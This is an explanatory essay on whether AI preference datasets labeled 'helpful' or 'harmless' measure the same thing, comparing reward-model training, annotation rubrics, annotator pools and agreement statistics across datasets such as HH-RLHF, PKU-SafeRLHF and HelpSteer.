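# Do preference datasets labeled "helpful" or "harmless" measure the same thing?

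## Preference datasets and what it means to measure the same thing

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label saying which response a judge preferred. Developers use these datasets to teach AI assistants which answers people want. In many public datasets, the label marks the more "helpful" response or the less "harmful" one. Researchers train on one dataset and test on another, or mix several together. Both practices assume that "helpful" and "harmful" mean the same thing in every dataset. Testing that assumption takes some machine learning, to see how labels affect training, and some measurement theory, which psychologists developed for a very similar problem.

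### From a pair of responses to a reward model

The AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, one of the oldest and most used of these datasets, in a typical way, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A paid worker typed a message to an AI assistant, saw two responses, picked one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the preferred one in training. Both tasks produced pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. Workers could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the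 comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

Suppose a worker asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One response lists five steps, and the other asks whether the stain is fresh and whether the jumper is washable. The worker picks the list. The dataset records the prompt, both responses and which one the worker chose, but not the reason for the choice.

A reward model is a language model that researchers have adapted to give each response a score. It learns from pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The model's probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is

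$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the chosen response pulls ahead. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all $N$ pairs, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

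$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the list of steps a score of 1.2 and the clarifying question 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives the worker's choice of the list a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the pair adds −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 to the total loss. If the worker had picked the clarifying question instead, the same scores would give that choice a probability of only 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the response the worker rejected, so the second label would change them more than twice as much (0.69 against 0.31). A mislabeled pair therefore has a large influence when the model would otherwise get it right.

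Only the difference between the two responses' scores matters. Adding 10 to both would change nothing, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also contains no term for helpfulness. The reward model learns whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, whether that is good advice, numbered lists or length, and people attach the label "helpful" afterwards.

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Chance is 50%. If a model's score gaps on four pairs are 0.8, 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5, its accuracy is 75%, and the gap of 0.1 counts as much as the gap of 2.0. Transfer accuracy is the same figure on a dataset that the model was not trained on. The approach can work well within one dataset. Bai and colleagues found that the score gaps of models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the rate of agreement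 with workers. A developer then uses the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Any misreading of "helpful" in the labels can therefore affect the assistant's responses.

### Where "helpful" and "harmless" came from

The two words come from a slightly earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant. They admitted that the criteria are ambiguous and that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the situation. They wrote that a helpful assistant should answer as concisely and efficiently as possible, but also that it should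 ask follow-up questions when it needs more information, so their notes on helpfulness would not settle the wine stain example.

In an appendix, Askell and colleagues point out that helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to a single criterion if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to provide a benefit always counts as harm. They kept both for convenience, because it is easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit.

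Bai and colleagues largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the workers' intuitions. They argued that human feedback should be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. As a result, the labels have no fixed definition that a later dataset could match.

HH-RLHF is old by the field's standards but still heavily used. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, describes it as the first open dataset to set out the helpful and harmless objectives, which Google DeepMind and Meta later adopted in training their Gemini and Llama 2 models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the dataset had over 28,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and that developers had used it to train more than 501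 public reward models.

### The datasets

Later datasets kept much of the vocabulary while changing the responses and the judges. The table lists those that matter most for the comparison.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Source of responses | Type of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 2022 | 118,000 comparisons | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Worker's pick of the more helpful response |
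| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 2022 | 44,000 comparisons | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | Worker's pick of the more harmful response, reversed for training |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 2022 | 385,000 preferences | Reddit users | Collective votes of Reddit users |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts | Several language models | Ratings by the language model GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2024 | 83,400 entries | Language models | Separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness |
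| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 samples | Language models | Graded human preference |
| LMArena | 2024 | Varies by release | Many language models | User's vote |
| PRISM | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | 21 language models | Participant's ratings |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 samples | 17 language models | Graded human preference, from −3 to 3 |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | About 200,000 comparisons | One language model, asked for four diverse responses | Annotator's pick |
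| RAIL | 2025 | – | Language models | Preference for the less harmful response |

The sizes are only roughly comparable, since some count comparisons and others count prompts or whole conversations. Even for one dataset, the count depends on the unit and the release. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) gives 83,400 preference entries for PKU-SafeRLHF, while *CleanRM* (2026) gives more than 30,000 dialogues. The Reddit figure comes from *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which describes preferences over answers in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Reddit and LMArena voters voted for whatever they liked, so these two datasets are a useful contrast with datasets labeled for a specific quality.

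Some preference labels are computed from graded ratings rather than recorded as a choice between two responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five graded judgments per pair, averaged and rounded the three that agreed best, and left the resulting ties out of reward-model training. PKU-SafeRLHF includes both preferences and severity levels for harm, and *CleanRM* derives its preference labels from the severity levels, so two research groups can both train on PKU-SafeRLHF but use different labels.

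RAIL is harder to classify. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward-model transfer, uses it as a harmlessness dataset. The name belongs to Responsible AI Labs, whose RAIL Score covers dimensions such as fairness, safety, privacy and user impact, according to *RAIL in the Wild* (Verma, Prasun and colleagues, 2025). *RAIL Guard* (2026) lists eight such dimensions and counts helpfulness as part of user impact. If the dataset's preferences are based on the same scheme, then the labels that Le and colleagues treat as measuring harmlessness also partly measure helpfulness.

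### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this kind of problem when several tests were supposed to measure the same trait. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts the psychologists' tools for computer science. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from something they can observe, such as income, using assumptions that may fail. For example, an artist with inherited wealth and a small income has a higher status than researchers would infer from income alone. Helpfulness is also a construct, and preference labels are the observations used to infer it.

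Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with height. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so even the average of a thousand reports is too high. Similarly, adding annotators to a preference dataset reduces the effect of careless mistakes but does not remove any bias the annotators share.

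Validity concerns whether the measurement captures the construct. In the classic treatment, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) place reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between measurements of the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Convergent validity is evidence that two measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart.

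Campbell and Fiske insist on testing both together, because every test combines a trait with a method, and the method also affects the scores. One of their examples uses data from 1934, in which schoolchildren rated their peers' character and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The scores depended far more on the method than on the trait being measured. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test.

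In preference data, the traits are helpfulness and harmlessness, and each dataset is a method, with its own prompts, responses, annotator pool and instructions. Two helpfulness datasets should agree more than a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset from the same company and the same workers. Transfer accuracy is a rough substitute for the correlations, because Campbell and Fiske compared tests that the same children had taken, whereas two preference datasets seldom contain the same pairs. Low transfer accuracy can therefore reflect differences in the material judged as well as disagreement about what is good.

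High agreement can mislead as well. Jacobs and Wallach discuss tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Two such tools may correlate well just because both use arrests as a proxy for crime, and the correlation then hides their shared flaw. Similarly, if the judges behind two preference datasets both favour long responses, a reward model trained on one dataset could do well on the other without having learned much about helpfulness.

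The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture the same construct because they have the same name. (The jangle fallacy is the assumption that two measures differ because their names do.) Machine learning research may be prone to the jingle fallacy. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 papers that measure social concepts such as bias or ideology from text. None fully established discriminant validity and only one fully established convergent validity, so studies of a concept with the same name can seem to build on each other while measuring different variables.

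A single dataset can also mix several meanings of "helpful". In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) imagine three annotators: one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third actionable. Asking them to judge the same pairs again a month later would not reveal the problem, because each would apply their own definition consistently, so the labels could be highly reliable while measuring three different constructs.

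Such differences are not necessarily all errors. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that it has several legitimate and sometimes conflicting understandings. They argue that many apparently technical disputes about how to measure it are disputes about values. Helpfulness seems similar. Someone who prefers the clarifying question about the jumper is not making a mistake, and more careful annotation would not necessarily make annotators agree.

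### Which prompts, which responses, which label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone picks a prompt $x$, a person or a model supplies responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a judge gives a label $\ell$. The probability of seeing any particular labeled pair is then a product:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2, \ell) = P(x) \cdot P(y_1, y_2 \mid x) \cdot P(\ell \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

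Only the last factor concerns anyone's preferences, but the first two determine which preferences the data can reveal. If both responses to every political question are neutral in tone, the labels can't show whether judges like neutrality. Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label.

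PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the middle factor can matter. Both projects gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations touching on values. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 language models, and the responses in a pair often differ in whether the model engages with a sensitive question at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and its responses differ more in content, such as whether they mention environmental concerns. PRISM therefore provides a reward model with plenty of evidence about refusals and much less about the environment, and would do so even if the same people had labeled both datasets.

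### Four explanations of poor transfer

Now suppose that a reward model trained on one helpfulness dataset does badly on another. The wine stain helps to separate the possible reasons.

**Label noise.** The second dataset's judges would have favoured the list of steps on a careful reading, but some were tired and clicked on the wrong response. The labels differ from what the dataset's own instructions, carefully applied, would give. Random noise has a predictable effect. If the model makes the right choice on a share $a$ of pairs and a share $e$ of the labels is flipped at random, measured accuracy is

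$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e$$

With $a$ = 0.9 and $e$ = 0.2, that comes to 74%, so a good model looks mediocre. But noise of this kind cannot take accuracy below 50% as long as the model is right more than half the time and fewer than half the labels are flipped. A result well below chance needs another explanation. Noise in the training dataset can also reduce accuracy, because the model learns from wrong labels.

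**Distribution shift.** The second dataset consists mostly of requests to repair computer code and has no household questions. The two datasets' judges might agree about every pair in either collection. But the prompts or the responses, which are the first two factors in the product, have changed, and the training data contained little information about the new ones.

**Different definitions.** The second dataset contains the same kind of question, but its judges prefer the clarifying question because to them a helpful assistant finds out what the user needs before giving advice. The third factor has changed, so the same pair gets a different label however carefully the judges work. A reward model that ignores which dataset a pair comes from cannot satisfy both groups, even with more training data or a better algorithm.

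**A brittle model** can fail on a second dataset even when the judges agree, the labels are clean and the training pairs contain enough information. For example, it may have learned to prefer numbered lists, a shortcut that worked only on the first dataset. Le and colleagues favour this type of explanation. They suspect that training on a single dataset can shift a model's internal representations away from broadly useful features and toward features peculiar to that dataset, and they improve transfer in many of their tests by penalising this drift.

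Brittleness and distribution shift are hard to distinguish, because a model's reliance on a shortcut shows up only when the data changes. A better training method could fix brittleness by getting the model to learn the shared quality from the data it already had, but fixing distribution shift requires collecting pairs of the missing kind.

The four can also operate at once, and an ordinary transfer test does little to tell them apart. Le and colleagues note that the datasets they compare may differ in prompts, response styles, annotation procedures and what the judges favour, all at once, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one of these, and representation drift may not be the only cause. Separating them requires changing one factor at a time, for instance by having new judges label the same pairs, or by keeping the judges and changing the pairs.

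## What annotators were told to prefer

A rubric is the set of instructions, written or implied, by which a judge labels a pair of responses. Comparing rubrics can reveal different definitions without any training or new labels. If a careful judge would pick different responses from the same pair under two datasets' rubrics, the datasets measure different things. The comparison has limits because annotators do not always follow instructions. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

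### Terms left to the workers

Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined in HH-RLHF, but Anthropic gave workers on the helpfulness task a page of expanded instructions. It asked them to consider whether a response was a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" either to help directly or to draw out information that would make helping easier later. It also told them that the assistant should be helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be.

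In one worked example on that page, a user wants to introduce a new dog to a cat. Anthropic faulted a friendly reply that asked the user to describe the pets, because the assistant could begin helping without a description. By that standard, asking whether the wine-stained jumper is washable counts in a response's favour only if the answer would change the advice. In another example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. An exact price is a terrible response, since the assistant cannot look prices up. An honest "I can't help" is a good response, but a better one admits the same limit and then gives a rough estimate.

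The instructions for the helpfulness task also included some harmlessness criteria: the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and it should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. A worker who followed these instructions could mark a refusal as the more helpful response.

Workers on the harmlessness task got much less guidance. Their task, known as red-teaming, was to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, and Anthropic did not explain what counts as harm. Partway through the project, it suggested on Slack that a group of selected workers ask for important information and "view factual inaccuracy as harmful". This group did not include a second group of workers, who mostly did red-teaming. Whether a wrong answer counted as harmful may therefore have depended on who labeled it and when.

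Later descriptions leave out some of this. *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, summarises the procedure in one sentence, in which workers label the response "deemed more helpful or harmless". That sentence omits the fact that workers on the harmlessness task picked the more harmful response.

### Relative and absolute harm

Picking the more harmful of two responses produces a relative label, which records only how the two compare. An absolute label records whether a response's harm exceeds some threshold, regardless of the other response. If the threshold is 5, a pair with harm levels of 1 and 2 gets the same kind of relative label as a pair with levels of 8 and 9, although both responses are acceptable in the first pair and neither is in the second.

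HH-RLHF contains only relative labels, so workers who saw two harmful responses could only indicate which was less bad, and developers who train on the dataset may then treat that response as a good one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* calls this an "illusion of choice." It also criticizes the lack of severity labels, which means that a mild pair counts as much as a severe one.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected both kinds of judgment. Annotators first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 19 categories of harm, which range from violence and privacy violation to copyright infringement and animal abuse. A response is safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Unsafe responses also get a severity level:

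- **Minor harm** has a slight, limited effect and breaks no law. People can deal with it themselves.
- **Moderate harm** may injure or even kill individuals and may break the law. It requires a government or professional agency to step in.
- **Severe harm** affects whole groups and requires national or international resources for recovery.

Annotators then compared the two responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They had to choose the safer one even if both had the same severity level, unless the responses were very similar. In one published pair, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both responses give advice and are labeled "severe harm", but annotators marked the second as less harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF records that the second response was chosen for harmlessness and also labels it unsafe, whereas HH-RLHF would record only that it was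 chosen.

The absolute labels change what a model can learn, because the Bradley–Terry loss alone gives the scores no fixed zero point. Ji and colleagues train a "cost model", which gives more harmful responses higher scores, and add a term for each response:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x, y)\big)$$

$C(x, y)$ is the cost, and $s$ is +1 if annotators labeled the response harmful and −1 if they labeled it harmless. For two harmless responses with costs of −2 and −1, the added terms come to about 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. If both costs rise by 10, the difference between them stays the same, but the added terms rise to about 17. The added terms therefore make zero a meaningful boundary between harmless and harmful. When human annotators separately graded responses for safety, the model's zero point fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe one.

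Training on relative labels can still produce absolute improvement. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which record which of two responses is less harmful but not whether either is harmless. They used the reward models to train assistants, then had a larger language model judge whether each response was harmless. It judged 96.6% of the largest assistant's responses harmless, against 75.5% for a version without reinforcement learning. However, an assistant that refused every request would also do very well on this test.

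A definition that lists categories of harm is still not neutral. In PKU-SafeRLHF, expressing a wish to overthrow the government counts as moderate harm to national security, even if nobody acts on it, and organising a medium-sized protest without permission counts as moderate harm to public order. Anthropic's US-based workers, left to their own intuitions, might well have disagreed. The boundaries between categories are also blurred. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, and acknowledge that annotators assigned categories differently.

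### Ranked criteria for helpfulness

The later datasets replace the friend or expert with ordered lists of criteria. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators judge helpfulness first by accuracy, then by how much relevant information a response contains, whether it is concise, and whether it follows the user's instructions. They judge safety separately, so a complete and accurate answer to a dangerous question counts as both very helpful and very unsafe.

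That separation is less clear in the examples. In one, two responses refuse to explain how to hurt someone with sulfuric acid, and the refusal that adds safety information is more helpful than the short one because it gives more information. In a published pair about bribing an official, annotators marked the response that warned the user and suggested a lawyer as both more harmless and more helpful than the one that explained how to pay the bribe. The written criteria do not explain why a lawful alternative is more helpful than a direct answer there. For the database theft, annotators marked the less safe response as more helpful, but both responses answered the question, so they had no lawful alternative to prefer.

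NVIDIA's guidelines for the two HelpSteer datasets deal more with the quality of ordinary answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then compare the two responses. In the comparison, following instructions came first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness (which now included following instructions), then coherence and clarity. They also noted that the best response is sometimes a clarifying question.

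Neither list includes harmlessness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators skip any request for unsafe content "regardless of user intent", even a novelist's question about how a fictional prisoner could build a bomb. They also skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. In the remaining requests, refusing is mostly a fault, and annotators can tick a box for an "unwarranted refusal". But a response that declines an impossible or undesirable request can still get the top helpfulness rating if it provides useful context and reasons.

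The rubrics can disagree about a pair even when they all value correctness. In one example from the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. The guidelines tell annotators to prefer the first because the user asked about the winner. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, a response that is mainly correct but has errors in its supplementary content counts as incorrect, and a pair is invalid if both responses are incorrect. PKU-SafeRLHF would therefore discard this pair, which HelpSteer3-Preference would keep with a clear label.

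The meaning of "helpful" also varies within HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators judging code consider whether it has enough comments and follows an established style, while those judging multilingual samples penalise responses in the wrong language. A reward model trained only on the code samples would partly learn good programming practice.

### Scores and votes

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rather than a human scored four responses to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and gave a short reason for each score. Developers who want preference pairs have to combine these scores into a single verdict. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) describes one common version, in which the response with the highest average score is labeled "chosen" and a random one of the other three is labeled "rejected".

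Averaging gives each quality the same weight, which is a decision about values. Two of the four scores, honesty and truthfulness, concern truth, and none directly concerns harm. Suppose a confident answer with some errors gets 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 3 for truthfulness, while a cautious, accurate answer gets the reverse. Both average 4, so one extra point on any score would decide the label.

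*Helpful or Safe?* re-scores 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to test what a single preference label captures. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on BeaverTails, a safety dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF, agreed on only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the labels encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That may be right, but the evidence is fairly weak, because many random pairs probably give a safety scorer little to judge and 45.2% is only slightly below chance.

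Voters have no rubric in the ordinary sense. Reddit users may vote for an answer because it is useful, funny or well timed. Sidahmed and colleagues nevertheless use the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is built from Reddit votes, to train and test models for helpfulness. LMArena users see two responses and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. Correctness affects a vote only as far as the voter notices it and cares about it.

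RAIL is at the other extreme, with many named qualities. Le and colleagues group it with the harmlessness datasets. But if its preferences follow the RAIL Score, which includes helpfulness under user impact, a response could be labeled "less harmful" because it was more useful.

The table compares the rubrics. A dash means that the question does not arise or that the rubric leaves it open.

| Dataset | Is the term defined? | How is harm judged? | Does a refusal count as harmless? | Does correctness count as helpful? | Are ties allowed? | Does one judgment mix both qualities? |
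|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Loosely, with examples | – | – | Yes | No | Partly |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | No | Relatively | Usually, in effect | – | No | – |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Yes | Relatively and absolutely | Yes | Yes, as first priority | No | Only in an additional overall label |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Yes, by ranked criteria | – | – | Yes | Not for individual annotators | – |
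| HelpSteer3-Preference | Yes, by scales and ranked criteria | Unsafe requests skipped | – | Yes | Not for individual annotators | Very little |
| UltraFeedback, averaged | By four scores | – | – | Yes, through truthfulness | Averages can tie | Mixes four qualities, none of them harm |
| Stanford Human Preferences | No | – | – | Up to the voters | – | Up to the voters |
| LMArena | No | – | – | Up to the voters | Yes | Up to the voters |
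| RAIL | By named dimensions | – | – | – | – | Yes, if labels follow the RAIL Score |

### A worked example: the locked car

In an invented example of how the rubrics apply to a pair of responses, a user has locked the keys inside their own car and asks how to get in. In the first response, the assistant says only that it cannot help with opening locked vehicles. In the second, it suggests trying the other doors, calling roadside assistance or a locksmith, and having proof of ownership ready.

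All the helpfulness rubrics favour the advice. HH-RLHF workers would see it as a reasonable attempt to help. In PKU-SafeRLHF, only the advice answers the question. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators would probably rate the advice "much better", the strongest option, because only it does what the user asked. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators would also mark the refusal as unwarranted, unless they mistook the prompt for a request to break into a car and skipped it. In UltraFeedback, the refusal might do well on honesty and truthfulness, but it would score lower than the advice on the other two criteria. Reddit and LMArena voters would very likely prefer the advice too, although no rule requires it.

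Harmlessness is harder to judge when one response gives advice on getting into a locked car and the other refuses to help. HH-RLHF workers have to pick the more harmful response, but neither is harmful, so they could all follow their instructions and still label the pair differently. One worker might pick the advice because it concerns getting into locked cars, which would make the refusal the chosen response. Another might pick the refusal because it leaves someone stranded. A third might indicate the weakest possible preference, and the pair would then be dropped from the dataset.

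In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators can easily judge each response safe on its own, so neither gets a severity level. They still have to say which is safer, because the two texts are not similar, but the guidelines give no rule for choosing between two safe responses. *CleanRM* derives preferences from the severity levels instead, and that method would find no winner here. For RAIL, the advice should do better on user impact, but the names of the other dimensions don't show which response would win overall.

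There would be more disagreement if the second response also explained how to work the lock open from outside. PKU-SafeRLHF annotators could judge it more helpful for the extra information and, separately, less safe. An HH-RLHF worker on the harmlessness task would have a clear reason to pick it as the more harmful response. A worker on the helpfulness task, who is the one locked out, would probably welcome the instructions.

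### For and against undefined terms

Anthropic left the terms open partly because intuitions are difficult to write down. Bai and colleagues also hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more careful checks. A fixed definition would have replaced the workers' views of harm with the company's. The political categories in PKU-SafeRLHF illustrate this drawback, since a developer who disagrees with them cannot avoid them by collecting more labels under the same rubric.

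The objection to leaving harmlessness undefined is that each worker supplies their own definition. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* found that workers on the harmlessness task had very different ideas of what they were looking for. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked about farts or what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. One asked whether time flows only forward, which is unlikely to provoke a harmful response. The audit concludes that this vagueness, which was intended to produce variety, makes the dataset a poor benchmark for safety.

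The two sides are partly talking about different things. Varied prompts help find unexpected failures, and defining harm might have discouraged some of those prompts. Varied standards for judging the responses are less clearly useful. Combining many people's judgments helps when they judge the same thing and their errors cancel out. In HH-RLHF, the worker who held a conversation normally also labeled it, so nobody else's judgment offset theirs. A reward model trained on all the conversations learns a blend of the workers' standards, weighted by how much each worker contributed. It seems better to leave the prompts open and define the standard for judging responses, or at least to record which standard each worker used.

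### Differences of substance and of format

The two rubrics differ in substance if the same person, carefully judging the same pair of responses under each, would prefer a different response.

By that test, grading a preference from −3 to 3 instead of just picking a response is mainly a matter of format, and so is picking the more harmful response and reversing the label. But because each HH-RLHF conversation continued from the worker's pick, choosing the more harmful response made red-teaming conversations steadily worse. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. They recommend that others ask workers to pick the better response. They had tried asking for the less harmful response in early experiments, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time,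 and made mistakes. The choice of instruction thus affected which responses entered the dataset and how accurately workers labeled them, but not the definition of harm.

Ratings and direct comparisons are also not fully interchangeable. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. But when the ratings were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. A dataset that derives its pairs from ratings would lose those preferences. Wang and colleagues also required each annotator to choose, but 22% of the samples were still ties after averaging. Leaving out ties doesn't change the definition of helpfulness, but it removes many of the close cases on which definitions are most likely to differ.

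Tie-breaking rules affect which response annotators prefer. If two responses seem equally good, HelpSteer annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one, while HH-RLHF workers only have to click near the middle of the scale. The definition of a slight preference also changed between HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The earlier dataset requires the responses to be equally correct and equally good at following instructions. The later one drops that condition and allows their overall ratings to differ by up to one point.

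The larger substantive differences between the rubrics are in whether a factual error can count as harm, whether an answer with a wrong detail counts as correct, how much weight honesty gets, and whether usefulness can make a response "less harmful". The first and last affect the harmlessness datasets, whose rubrics have less in common. For ordinary requests, annotators following the different helpfulness rubrics would mostly prefer the same response. If differences between rubrics were the main cause of poor transfer, reward models should transfer better among the helpfulness datasets than among the harmlessness datasets.

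## Who gives the labels and how consistent they are

Two people can apply the same rubric differently. The judges behind public preference datasets range from a team of full-time annotators in Beijing to anonymous Reddit users. If a dataset's judges often disagree, its labels are a poor guide to any construct, but close agreement among them doesn't show that their labels measure the same thing as another dataset's.

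### The annotator pools

Crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF. In the HelpSteer3-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues blame the low quality of such early datasets partly on limited checks of the workers' labels.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators with experience of similar work, at about $8 to $9 an hour. Labels in an earlier project had been inconsistent even after extensive annotator training, so the researchers showed annotators GPT-4's recommended labels for each response, with explanations, before they made their own decisions. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of the finished labels, and annotators had to redo any batch in which fewer than 80% of those passed. Human inspectors and researchers then checked smaller samples. An annotator who often disagreed with GPT-4 would therefore have had trouble getting work accepted, and the labels partly reflect how GPT-4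 classifies harm.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a much larger pool, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. They could search the internet but not use language models. Scale AI managed most of the annotators, and another company, Translated, managed the multilingual ones. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one response "better", while Translated's gave more hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained people differently, but they also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier. Easier prompts seem the more likely explanation, because Scale AI's annotators also gave hedged judgments for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones.

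GPT-4 is the only judge in UltraFeedback. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 picks the correct response in 86.0% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a test for reward models, and tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Asking GPT-4 to judge the same responses again would not reveal this bias, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

Reddit and LMArena users choose what to vote on. A Reddit label combines the votes of whoever happened to read the thread. An LMArena user judges responses to their own prompt, so there is usually no second judge to compare them with. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who scored the responses in their own conversations from 1 to 100. Its raters are more varied than those of most datasets, but different people seldom judged the same response.

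### What the agreement figures measure

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items that two judges label the same way. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier project from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, reports that crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments. When annotators had to combine both qualities in one judgment, agreement fell to 61.7%.

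For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report raw agreement of 82.3% between crowdworkers and GPT-4, 85.1% between crowdworkers and the quality control team, and 88.2% between the project manager and the researchers. These figures look much better, but the crowdworkers had already seen GPT-4's recommendations, so their judgments were not independent.

Raw agreement also depends on how often judges would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

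$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, provide the figures for a worked example. They took 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part, and had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge them, two per pair. The annotators preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37% of the time, and had no preference in the other 20%. Two people choosing at random with those frequencies would agree on

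$$0.43^2 + 0.37^2 + 0.20^2 \approx 0.36$$
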